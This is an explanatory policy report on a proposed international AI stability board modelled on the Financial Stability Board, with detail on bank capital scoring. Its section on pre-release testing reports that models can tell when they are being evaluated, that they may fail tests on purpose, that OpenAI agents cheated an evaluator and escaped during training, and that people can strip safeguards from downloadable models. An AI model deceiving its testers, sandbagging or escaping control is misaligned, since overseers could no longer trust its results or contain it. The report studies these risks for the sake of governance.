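A board with blocking power could stop a company that refuses to listen, provided the company's government has joined. Its mistakes would also do more harm. A model that can attack software can also help defenders repair it, and a needless delay would keep it from them while developers in countries outside the board caught up. Neither Carney nor Solomon is on record as asking for a board with this power. Washington's directive in June shows that a government can cut off access to a model within days, and the United States seems very unlikely to hand that decision to a board that could outvote it.

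### How much can testing before release achieve?

All three versions of the board rely on the tests being right. The great advantage of testing a model before release is that the company can still add safeguards, limit the customers or keep the model back, and nobody outside depends on it yet. Tests can also give solid evidence of a dangerous ability, such as when a model breaks into a well-defended network in a laboratory. Testers learn much less when the model fails, because it may have lacked a tool or a hint that a determined criminal would supply.

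They learn even less if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and cheated an evaluator during the events that led to the Hugging Face incident.

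Testers can partly address this by making tests look more like ordinary work, watching how the model behaves after release, and examining its internal workings. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the internal patterns by which the model represented a situation as a test, which made it misbehave somewhat more often. An outside board could do this only if the company agreed to give it access to the model's internal workings or the law required it. The problem is also more serious for tests of honesty than for tests of hacking ability. A model that hides its bad behaviour can pass an honesty test by being honest while the test lasts. To hide its hacking ability, it would have to fail on purpose, which is possible, but testers can make it harder by training the model on the task first.

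A second weakness is that companies use models before they release them, as OpenAI did with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Oversight could begin earlier, when a company first lets a powerful model act as an agent on its own systems. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators permanent access would allow that, and California's SB 53 already required large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

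Earlier testing does not entirely solve the problem, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was training and testing them, and no earlier test can show whether a model's first test is safe. A board could require that the first test be run in a secure place, with network restrictions that somebody other than the company has checked. For the hypothetical company, this would mean an outside inspection months before the planned release, when it may not know how capable its model will be.

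Downloadable models present the opposite problem, because the danger continues long after release and nobody can end it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off the user. In 2025, Anthropic banned accounts belonging to hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, after they used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. If the hackers had downloaded the model, Anthropic could not have cut them off this way, and they could also have removed the model's safeguards with some further training. A board with the power to recall such a model could stop the developer from distributing it, but could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

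Before releasing a downloadable model, developers can test a version modified as a criminal might modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe how they trained one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, before their release in August 2025, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its own "high" level of danger. A board could require such a test before release. But it would be relying on the testers to foresee what thousands of strangers will do with the model over several years, so the danger threshold should probably be lower for a downloadable model than for one that a company can switch off.

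Carney has a particular reason to be careful about restricting these models. In June he complained that Canada had too few options when Washington's directive took Fable away. No foreign government can take away a model that Canadians have already downloaded, which makes these models a good backup but also makes them dangerous to release. Strict rules against them could leave Canada more dependent on a few American companies.

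Even accurate tests will only delay some dangers, because other developers, some of whom may be outside the board's reach, will eventually build models with the same abilities. Narayan, whose government has been testing models for longer than most, told Fortune that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must harden their defences, The Next Web reported. Testing and stronger defences work best together. In the hypothetical case, the tests identified particular flaws in particular software weeks before the release. If the board gave that information to the people who maintain the software, they could repair it before anyone used this model, or a rival's, to attack it. Even a purely advisory board could pass on the information, provided the company or the institute shares it in time.

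## How does the Financial Stability Board work?

The FSB grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 set up the forum in February 1999, after a financial crisis had spread from Thailand to much of Asia and then to Russia and Brazil. They were following the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, then head of Germany's central bank (FSB, 2018). The forum compiled the financial standards that various international bodies had already written and chose 12 to promote around the world.

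The Financial Stability Forum, the board's predecessor, had trouble getting countries to adopt international financial standards. *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) traces this to a "basic legitimacy problem", because the forum had left out the countries whose practices it most wanted to change. Developing countries also had few seats on the bodies that wrote the standards, and felt less committed to them.

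The crisis of 2008 started in the United States and Europe, which made it harder for rich countries to keep setting the rules by themselves. When the G20 leaders met in London in April 2009, they agreed to relaunch the forum as the FSB, with a broader mandate and more members, including China, India, Brazil and the other G20 countries that had been outside it. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September, according to The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009). The leaders signed no treaty, so no parliament had to ratify anything. The FSB did not become a separate legal entity until January 2013, when it was established as a non-profit association under Swiss law.

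Carney became chair in November 2011, when Mario Draghi left to run the European Central Bank. That month the FSB published its first list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. In 2015 it agreed that these banks must issue a minimum amount of debt that regulators can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses. The same year Carney set up a group of executives and investors, led by the businessman Michael Bloomberg, to recommend what companies should tell the public about their exposure to climate change. Its recommendations were voluntary, but Britain later made large companies follow them.

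It is hard to say how much of this was Carney's doing. He was chair for seven years, one more than the charter normally allows, so his colleagues evidently valued him. But the G20 had asked for many of the banking reforms before he arrived, and an FSB chair has little formal power. The chair runs the meetings, proposes people for the main posts and speaks for the organisation in public.

### Members and decisions

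The FSB's members are public authorities, and one country can have several. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), Canada takes part through its finance department, its central bank and its banking supervisor. The United States sends the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FSB includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, according to an FSB press release (2026). Russia and China are among them. The European Central Bank and the European Commission also belong, as do the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the international committees that write standards for banking, insurance, securities and accounting. About 70 other jurisdictions can give their views through six regional groups, but they don't vote.

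Banks are not members either, but the chair may invite private companies to particular sessions after consulting the members. The FSB also consults the public on its proposals, so the industry can comment while they are still drafts.

The plenary, a meeting of central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, makes all of the FSB's decisions. Larger economies and financial centres get more seats, but these matter less than they would in a parliament because the plenary decides by consensus. In practice, one determined member can block a standard or have it weakened until it no longer objects. The FSB accepts this because the same officials have to apply the standard at home, and they are more likely to do so if they agreed to it.

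A steering committee guides the work between plenary meetings. Four standing committees do most of the preparation: one looks for weaknesses in the financial system, one coordinates policy, one checks whether members have done what they promised, and one handles the budget. The secretariat in Basel has a few dozen staff, some on loan from member authorities. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, hosts the secretariat and pays for much of the FSB's work.

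Article 23 of the charter reads, "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." A government that ignores an FSB standard therefore breaks no law, and nobody can sue or fine it. Lawyers call nonbinding commitments like these soft law. Members do promise in the charter to apply international financial standards and to submit to peer review, in which other members examine what they have done. The FSB publishes the results. After a bad report, investors may charge a country's banks more to borrow, or foreign regulators may watch those banks more closely, and finance officials take both possibilities seriously.

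### The extra capital rule

The FSB's best-known rule makes the world's most important banks hold extra capital. Capital is money that a bank has raised from its shareholders or kept from its profits, and does not have to pay back. The bank can lend this money out and does not have to keep it as cash in a vault. If loans go bad, the losses come out of capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can lose a lot and still repay its depositors.

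The 2008 crisis exposed the weakness that the rule addresses. Governments rescued large banks because letting them fail looked worse, and lenders concluded that lending to such a bank was safe however it behaved. The bank could then borrow cheaply and take more risk. It keeps the profits in good years, but other banks, other countries and taxpayers share the losses in a bad one. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the official text of the scoring method, adds that one country's regulator cannot deal with this alone, because the damage from a large bank's failure crosses borders.

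The G20 leaders asked the FSB for proposals at their 2009 Pittsburgh summit. The FSB gave the technical work to the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules on bank capital. The committee published a draft for comment in July 2011 and a final method that November. The FSB combined the method with other measures and published the package with its first list of banks, and the G20 leaders endorsed it at Cannes. The process took a little over two years, when governments were frightened and banks had little power to object.

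The endorsement was not legally binding, but it meant each head of government had publicly accepted the rule before national regulators began writing it into their own law.

### How a bank gets its score

The Basel Committee gives each large bank a score for how much damage its failure would do. The score doesn't depend on how likely the bank is to fail, so even a very cautious bank can have a high score.

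Five categories count for a fifth of the score each:

- size;
- business across borders;
- connections with other financial institutions;
- how hard it would be for customers to get the same services elsewhere;
- complexity.

The committee measures these with 13 indicators, such as the payments a bank processes. For each indicator, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplies the result by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total scores 300. The committee averages the indicators within each category, with slightly different weights in one category, and then averages the five categories. It caps the score for hard-to-replace services at 500, because a few banks that dominate payments or hold securities for investors were scoring higher overall than it had intended.

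A hypothetical bank has total exposures, roughly its loans, investments and other commitments, of €3.37 trillion. Banks in the sample had exposures of €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The bank's share is 3%, so it scores 300 for size. If it scores 350 for cross-border business, 260 for connections, 240 for hard-to-replace services and 250 for complexity, its five scores add up to 1,400 and average 280.

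A score of 130 or more normally puts a bank on the list. Above that, the committee divides the scores into bands, which it calls buckets, each with a higher capital requirement than the one below. The current bands and the newest list, which the FSB published on 25 November 2026, look like this:

| Band | Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
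| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1: JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5: Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7: Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

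The list has the same 29 banks as in 2025. Two are Canadian, Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto-Dominion, and both are in the lowest band. The number of banks in each band comes from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets as Last* (2026), and most of the names come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

The invented bank's score of 280 puts it in band 2, so its extra requirement is 1.5%. This is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A loan to an ordinary company may count in full, for instance, while a bond from a trusted government counts for nothing. If the bank has risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, the sum is:

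$$\$1{,}000 \text{ billion} \times 0.015 = \$15 \text{ billion}$$

The $15 billion comes on top of what every bank must have. International rules require an ordinary bank to have capital of this quality worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a cushion of 2.5%. For a bank of this size that is $70 billion, so the extra requirement brings the total to $85 billion. If its score rose from 280 to 330, it would enter band 3 and need another $5 billion. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so the bank has a reason to stay below 330, perhaps by selling a complicated business. The Basel Committee likewise keeps the top band empty to discourage JPMorgan Chase and other banks from growing into it.

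A bank that moves to a higher band must meet the higher requirement from the January fourteen months after the list appears, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). BNP Paribas moved from band 2 to band 3 in November 2026, so it has until January 2028. Mitsubishi UFJ moved to a lower band, and a lower requirement takes effect immediately unless the national authorities delay it.

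Supervisors may argue that a score is misleading, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence. They must give stronger reasons to lower the requirement for a bank from their own country than to raise it. For a foreign bank, they need stronger evidence to raise the requirement than to lower it. The committee says it adopted both rules because it is setting minimum standards. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the committee.

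The method has weaknesses. Because a score measures a bank's share of the total, it does not change if all the banks grow at the same rate. The sample's exposures rose by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, so a bank could have grown by 69% without raising its size score, though its failure would presumably do more damage. Banks can also lower their scores by shrinking for a few days around the reporting date. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this.

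### From Basel into national law

The rule doesn't bind any bank until a country's authorities write it into their own law, and they can make it stricter. An American regulation reproduced on the website CustomsMobile applies the same 130-point cut-off to banking groups based in the United States. But the Federal Reserve also calculates a second score that reflects how heavily a bank relies on short-term borrowing, and the bank must meet whichever requirement is higher. As a result, six American banks face larger requirements than they would under the international rule, according to the website Risk.net. It also reported that planned changes at the Federal Reserve could narrow the difference.

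Next, other countries check the work. In 2016 a Basel Committee team compared the international standard with the rules for these banks in China, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, where all the listed banks then had their headquarters. The team found that all five complied, even though the standard was not legally binding.

A review of this sort compares a country's rules with the standard, so it can miss a country that copies the standard faithfully but supervises its banks badly. The FSB's own peer reviews look more widely at whether countries can do what a reform requires. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that one such review, published in October 2026, found gaps in the public funds that countries need to support a failing bank temporarily while regulators reorganise it. The FSB cannot close such gaps itself, but it can recommend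 changes, name the countries that have not made them and review them again later.

### Has it worked?

The extra capital rule is among the FSB's clearest successes. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the wider reforms it belongs to: better-quality capital, higher minimum requirements and new buffers for downturns. Some countries would probably have raised requirements without the FSB, because banks and national regulators had become more careful after the crisis. The FSB's contribution is easier to see in the common method. Without one, each government would have had a reason to set looser rules for its own banks so that they could undercut foreign ones.

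Other reforms went less well, even when every government had agreed to them. After 2008 the G20 wanted safer, more transparent trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. By 2022, 23 of the FSB's 24 jurisdictions had broad rules requiring firms to report their trades, but only 13 had comparable rules for moving standard contracts onto trading platforms. Reporting costs the industry little, whereas moving trades onto platforms changes how dealers make money.

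Countries can be slow to apply a standard once the fear of a crisis has faded, as the last part of the post-crisis capital reforms shows. The Basel Committee agreed it in December 2017 and wanted countries to apply it from January 2022, then allowed them another year because of the pandemic. The European Union began applying most of it in 2025, and Britain postponed it until 2027. In the United States, regulators proposed a version in 2023 that they expected to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against it, and a year later the Federal Reserve official in charge suggested an increase of about 9% for the biggest of them. None of these governments had left the FSB or renounced the agreement.

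Cross-border payments are a similar case. The G20 set targets for making them cheaper and faster, including one for three-quarters of them to arrive within an hour by the end of 2027. In late 2025 the FSB (2025) reported that progress was too slow to meet the targets. A year later, in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border* (2026), it was still asking national authorities and private companies to do their part.

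### The failure of Credit Suisse

The most serious test of the rules for important banks came in March 2023. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was on the FSB's list in the lowest band. It had gone through years of scandals and losses, and customers withdrew so much money that deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022 alone. Yet at the end of that year its capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. On 15 March 2023, Swiss authorities said the bank met its requirements for capital and for liquidity, meaning ready money to pay out. Four days later they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs.

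The FSB's standards already included a plan for this situation. Regulators should be able to take over a failing bank, make shareholders and bondholders absorb its losses and keep its essential services going, without using public money. The Swiss authorities chose the sale to UBS instead. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's potential losses on the assets it took over, and the central bank lent very large sums, some of it with a state guarantee. Regulators also wiped out bonds worth about 16 billion francs, while shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received something for their shares.

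The collapse of Credit Suisse is evidence against the extra capital rule, though weaker evidence than it may seem. Capital covers losses on loans and investments, but Credit Suisse suffered a run, and customers who no longer trust a bank will withdraw their money whatever its capital ratio. The score that put it in the lowest band measures only the damage a bank's failure would do, not the bank's health. The case is stronger evidence against the plans for winding up a large bank. The FSB reviewed it that October and concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the standard procedure. If so, officials had a well-prepared plan available that weekend in March but chose a state-backed merger because they considered it less risky.

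The merger also left Switzerland with one enormous bank instead of two large ones, and UBS moved up to the second band that year. But depositors lost nothing, the rescued bank's services continued, and there was no chain of failures like the one after Lehman Brothers. These outcomes were probably due in large part to the money behind the rescue.

The FSB responded with a peer review of Switzerland, published in February 2024, which recommended more staff and stronger powers for the Swiss bank regulator. Switzerland could choose whether to follow the advice. In June 2025 its government proposed rules that would make UBS hold roughly $26 billion more capital, and UBS objected.

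### The FSB's review of its own record

By 2025 so many reforms were unfinished that the FSB commissioned a review of how it monitors them. Randal Quarles, the American former central banker who succeeded Carney as FSB chair, led the review. In an unusually frank interim report that October, the FSB (2025) found that its own members had not implemented the reforms fully, consistently and on time, which left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

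The FSB then shifted its effort from writing new policy to getting members to apply what they had already agreed, according to an FSB summary (2025). In its October 2026 follow-up, the FSB examined how far its own way of designing policy helps countries put it into practice. A standard may be hard to put into practice from the day the plenary adopts it if it is vague enough for everyone to accept, or if it needs a new law in a country with a divided parliament.

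The financial system also changed while members worked through the old list. Investment funds, insurers and other institutions that are not banks had assets of $256.8 trillion in 2024 and were growing twice as fast as banks, according to an FSB press release. Tighter rules for banks may have pushed some business to these institutions, although funds would have grown anyway as markets rose and people saved for retirement. The FSB's strongest rule covers 29 banks, and a growing share of the risk lies outside them.

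### Bailey's warnings about AI

The FSB was monitoring AI in finance before frontier models worried heads of government. In October 2025 it gave the G20 a report on how financial firms were adopting AI and what could go wrong. Andrew Bailey, the current chair, was much more alarmed in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026. The FSB published the letter three days later, as they met in Asheville, North Carolina.

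Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. He wrote that frontier models could change the speed, scale and cost of an attack, undermining confidence in the whole financial system. The danger is greater because many banks rely on the same few technology companies. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial*, quoted Bailey's call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

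He advised banks to expect to learn of more flaws in their software and to have less time to fix each one. They should also be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing left on them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Bailey saw a second danger in the money going into AI. Share prices of AI-related companies were high, some investors had borrowed to buy them, and AI companies and cloud providers had invested in one another. A sharp fall in prices could spread losses through those links even if every AI model worked perfectly.

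Bailey then went beyond the usual business of a financial regulator. He wrote that steps to support safe release and use of AI models "on a global basis" should be a priority, Vasques (2026) reported in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*. Many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to the Reuters report by Seers. Bailey added that differences between countries' laws and defences could themselves become a danger, since an incident in a weakly protected country can do harm far beyond it. He made this argument two weeks before Amodei's essay and about three weeks before the first reports of Carney's call. He did not propose a new institution and offered only to look at what the FSB could do "within its mandate and expertise".

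His next letter, published on 12 October before a G20 meeting in Bangkok, came with a final set of sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, which the FSB had revised after public consultation. The practices are for financial institutions that use AI, such as a bank that wants a model to assess loans or answer customers. Bailey expected safe adoption to remain an important part of the FSB's work in 2027.

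The FSB's remit is finance. Its charter lets it write standards where no other international body has responsibility, but only to close gaps in regulation that threaten financial stability. It could reasonably tell banks what to demand of an AI supplier, or ask regulators to examine how many banks depend on the same model. It has no mandate to decide whether a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is safe to release, and no laboratory to test one. Bailey addressed his appeal for safer releases to finance ministers and central bankers, most of whom have no authority over the companies that build the models.

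## Can oversight designed for banks work for AI?

Since the FSB covers only finance, Carney favours a separate institution for AI, modelled on it. Others had proposed this years earlier, and their plans show how much of the FSB's design would have to change to suit technology companies.

### Two earlier proposals

One of the plans came from Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, who proposed a "Digital Stability Board" in 2019. Fay and Medhora (2021) worked out the details for the G20 in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*.

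They were thinking mainly of platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, with AI as one subject among several. They compared the platforms to the banks of the 1990s and 2000s, which grew enormous under light regulation because officials believed that self-interest and reputation would restrain them. The board they proposed would first coordinate technical standards for data and algorithms. It would then check whether countries applied the standards, look for new risks and publish an annual report on them. Countries could adapt the rules to their own values.

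Members of the FSB review one another, and banks have no seat. Fay and Medhora proposed that the platforms join the new board's discussions and undergo peer review themselves. The board would also need access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expected the platforms to resist this, but pointed out that banks and drug companies already open their records to regulators. Those companies do so because national law compels them, and no such law would have required the platforms to open their records to the proposed board. The G20 did not create the board.

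*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed bolder measures: a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, an arrangement between the United States and China to stop the spread of dangerous systems, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to deal with AI crises. Ian Bremmer founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection. They called the overall approach "technoprudential", after the "macroprudential" work of the FSB and similar bodies, which watch the financial system as a whole as well as individual banks.

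Bremmer and Suleyman's board would pool expertise from many countries and deal directly with the most important AI companies. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB cannot give governments or banks such orders. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to sign international agreements, because governments "neither understand nor control AI", though states would keep a final veto. Suleyman had an obvious interest in this, but he and Bremmer had a point, since three years later Australia had to learn from OpenAI what the company's agent had done.

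| | Digital Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Technology stability board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Fay and Medhora | Bremmer and Suleyman | Carney and Solomon |
| Subject | Platforms, data and AI | AI that could upset relations between states | AI safety |
| Main work | Standards, monitoring and risk reports | Preventing and responding to crises | Evaluating models before release, according to Solomon |
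| Role of companies | Take part and undergo peer review | Deal directly with the board | Undecided |
| Power over companies | Access to data and algorithms | Removal of dangerous models | Undecided |

Evan Solomon, now Carney's AI minister, hosted an episode of GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2023) on which Bremmer and Suleyman discussed their article, so he has probably known about the idea of a stability board for AI since then. The reports of his and Carney's remarks don't credit either of the earlier proposals.

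Experts had published little about Carney's proposal by early December 2026, and they had little to assess without a founding text. Scholars have argued more about whether AI oversight should copy an existing institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists financial standard-setters among the models scholars have considered, along with bodies for aviation, climate science and arms control. It reports that many scholars think it would be wrong to replicate any single institution, and that some expect a patchwork of overlapping ones. On that view, the useful question is which parts of the Financial Stability Board would work for AI.

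### What banks and AI companies have in common

Carney's comparison works best for harm that crosses borders. Before 2008, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits from about 300,000 British savers through an online account, Icesave. Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank. When Landsbanki failed, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not pay the British savers, so the British government did. Britain had been exposed to a foreign company it did not supervise, much as Australia was exposed to OpenAI.

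The home supervisor of a large international bank regularly meets supervisors from the other countries where the bank does business, in a group called a supervisory college. A similar group for OpenAI would give Australian officials an American counterpart who knew the company and whom they could call. But it would need an American official with a right to the information, and much of the comparison with banks runs into difficulty on this point.

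Bremmer and Suleyman thought AI needed international rules more than most global problems do. Any country that cuts its emissions helps a little with climate change, but they argued that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one dangerous model can spread everywhere. If they are right, a board would be more valuable but also harder to build. The FSB can manage with 24 jurisdictions because they are home to nearly all the biggest banks. Frontier AI companies are based in even fewer countries, but people anywhere can copy a downloadable model.

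As in banking, a few AI companies matter far more than the rest. The FSB's list has 29 banks, and a list of frontier AI companies would be shorter. A board could concentrate on them and leave start-ups alone, as Bremmer and Suleyman suggested. But a company can matter because many people depend on it or because it builds dangerous things. A bank with more customers and more lending usually does more damage when it fails, whereas an AI model can be dangerous without having any customers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was for OpenAI's internal use and had none. On a score like the one the Basel Committee gives banks, it would get close to zero for size, business across borders and how hard it would be to replace.

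A board could partly solve this by listing companies instead of models, so that OpenAI's duties would cover whatever it ran internally. A new company with a powerful model and no customers would still escape oversight. The comparison with banks therefore fits Carney's concern in June about depending on a few suppliers better than it fits the alarm in September about losing control.

Countries may also loosen their rules to attract business, and bank capital rules are a good example of how to stop them. In the early 1980s the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, which held much less. American regulators agreed on a common measure with Britain in January 1987. Banks from other countries wanted to operate in New York and London, so their governments had a strong reason to join. The Basel Committee published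 the first international capital standard in July 1988.

American AI companies now make much the same complaints about Chinese competitors as American banks once made about Japanese ones. The banking history suggests that the government with the strictest rules has the most to gain from common ones, and that two governments with large markets can start without waiting for others. A similar approach might work for AI if, say, Europe and North America refused to admit models that had not met the board's standard. It would work less well for downloadable models, which don't need permission to enter a market.

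Carney's model can also be set up quickly. Fay and Medhora stressed that the FSB "is not treaty based", and in 2009 the G20 leaders endorsed its charter less than six months after agreeing to create it. By contrast, the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which governments finished in 1996, has still not taken effect. But frightened governments can make treaties quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty in September on warning one another of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. Fear may have affected the pace more than legal form did in both 1986 and 2009.

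Quick agreement also does not guarantee quick protection. Fay and Medhora wrote that the FSB had "managed, and delivered" the reform of financial regulation, but the FSB's own review four years later was much less favorable.

### Can a board coordinate regulators that do not exist?

When Canada's banking supervisor agrees to a standard in Basel, it can apply that standard to Royal Bank of Canada under powers it already has. Many members of an AI board would lack such powers, because they would be ministries, or institutes that test models only with the companies' permission. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready* reported that Bailey had warned the G20 of this gap. Even the United States relies on voluntary agreements.

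*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues on similar grounds that Americans should focus on governing AI at home. Chances for international cooperation may be rare and brief, and a country with a working system would be best placed to take them. The paper's preferred system relies on private organisations, which it says can operate across borders more easily than governments.

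International standards have sometimes helped to create national powers, although it is sensible to want national rules first. Before 2008 many countries had no authority that could take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running. In 2011 the FSB adopted a standard under which every member should have one, and the European Union passed its law in 2014. Under an AI standard, each country could likewise be expected to give an agency the power to demand test results. But finance ministries and central banks already had experienced staff to write such laws and press for them, whereas some countries would be starting with a few officials in a digital ministry.

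Private organisations could also fit into a board like the FSB. The International Accounting Standards Board, which belongs to the FSB, is a private body. It writes accounting rules but needs governments to make them compulsory, as more than 140 jurisdictions have done for most of their listed companies.

In the meantime, a board could build on the AI safety institutes. Many of them formed an international network in 2024 to share information about tests and risks and to promote "mutual recognition" of national risk assessments, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Under mutual recognition, Canada would, for example, accept a British assessment of a model instead of repeating it. The institutes would need to trust one another's methods, and a board could help them agree on which methods to use. None of this needs new legal powers as long as companies keep cooperating.

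Regulators of other industries can also press AI companies through the companies' customers. A banking supervisor could tell banks not to rely on an AI supplier that refuses to report incidents. This would give the supplier a good commercial reason to report, but it would not affect companies with no regulated customers.

A lack of regulators would therefore severely weaken a board that relied on enforcement from the start. It would matter less if the board began by comparing tests and sharing information, provided governments used the time to pass laws.

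### How would a board measure danger?

A bank's capital ratio is a single number that supervisors in Ottawa and Beijing can calculate in the same way. No such number exists for AI. Testers can report that a model broke into a particular network, but they cannot combine that result with measures of its knowledge of biology and its tendency to deceive people to produce a meaningful overall score.

Lawmakers have used computing power as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. California's SB 53 applies to models above $10^{26}$. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't measure what a model can do. Bremmer and Suleyman noted in 2023 that open-source developers had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 within three years, using models less than a sixtieth of its size. A fixed threshold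 will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power.

Bank capital is a weaker measure than it looks, however, because regulators have to decide how risky each asset is. Under American rules before the 2008 crisis, a bank typically needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, and $4 for every $100 of ordinary home loans. It needed only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities built out of home loans:

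$$\$100 \times 0.20 \times 0.08 = \$1.60$$

Regulators set the figure at 0.20 because they judged these securities to be a fifth as risky as a company loan. Many of the securities then collapsed in value. The regulators had agreed on a number before they had an accurate one, and they corrected it later.

This history shows that countries can start working together without a perfect measure. But a bad measure can add to the danger, as the low requirement did by giving banks a reason to buy the securities that ruined some of them. Similarly, an AI company might release a model it would otherwise have held back because the model received a favourable score. A board would do better to set separate thresholds for separate abilities, such as whether a model can attack a well-defended network without expert help. Testing each ability has its own limits, but an error about biology would not be obscured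 by averaging it with other results.

A board could also start with incident reports, which do not require anyone to measure danger in advance. If an agent enters a computer system without permission, officials can record what happened, how long the company took to notice and how it responded. After several hundred such reports, they would have some evidence about which warning signs matter. Carney suggested this kind of approach in Shenzhen. The FSB did something similar for finance in April 2025, when it published a common format that financial firms can use to report cyberattacks and other operational failures, so that a firm working in several countries need not describe the same event differently in each one.

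Incident reports are the best starting point for overseeing AI, because countries can agree on what counts as an incident long before they agree on how dangerous a model is. But the reports cover only what companies notice and admit, and they will not help anyone foresee a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### Can the rules keep up?

The FSB and the Basel Committee took about 26 months, from 2009 to 2011, to produce the extra capital rule. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. At that rate, it would multiply over 26 months by:

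$$10^{26/12} \approx 147$$

Other estimates put the growth at four or five times a year, which would still mean a 20-fold to 33-fold increase. A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its computing power, but by the time officials finished writing a standard for one generation of models, a newer generation would be in use. Banks also change, but loans worked in much the same way in 2011 as in 2009.

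A board could cope with this partly by choosing rules that stay useful as AI changes. For example, it could require that safeguards survive outside testers' attempts to break them, since testers can change their methods as the models change. A requirement to test for one known method of attack may be useless within a year. The FSB and the Basel Committee also separate the rule from its details. They update the list of banks every year and revise the scoring method from time to time, without asking heads of government to renegotiate the whole rule.

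Bremmer and Suleyman wanted AI governance to be "agile" because they thought nobody could specify it fully at the outset. They did not explain how a body of many governments would manage this. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) decides by consensus, which would slow an AI board down. An AI board could instead let a technical committee change the tests by majority vote and require consensus only for new duties. Governments would have to trust the committee a good deal, and some would worry that a rival government might use it to hurt their companies.

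Standards are the wrong tool for an emergency. If an AI agent is spreading through computers in several countries, officials need a contact list and some authority to disconnect machines. A board could keep the list up to date and run practice exercises, but the authority would have to come from national law.

### Military secrets

China and Russia both belong to the Financial Stability Board, and Russia kept its membership after invading Ukraine in 2022. Rival governments can meet to discuss financial regulation because a large bank's capital ratio is public and of little military use to an enemy.

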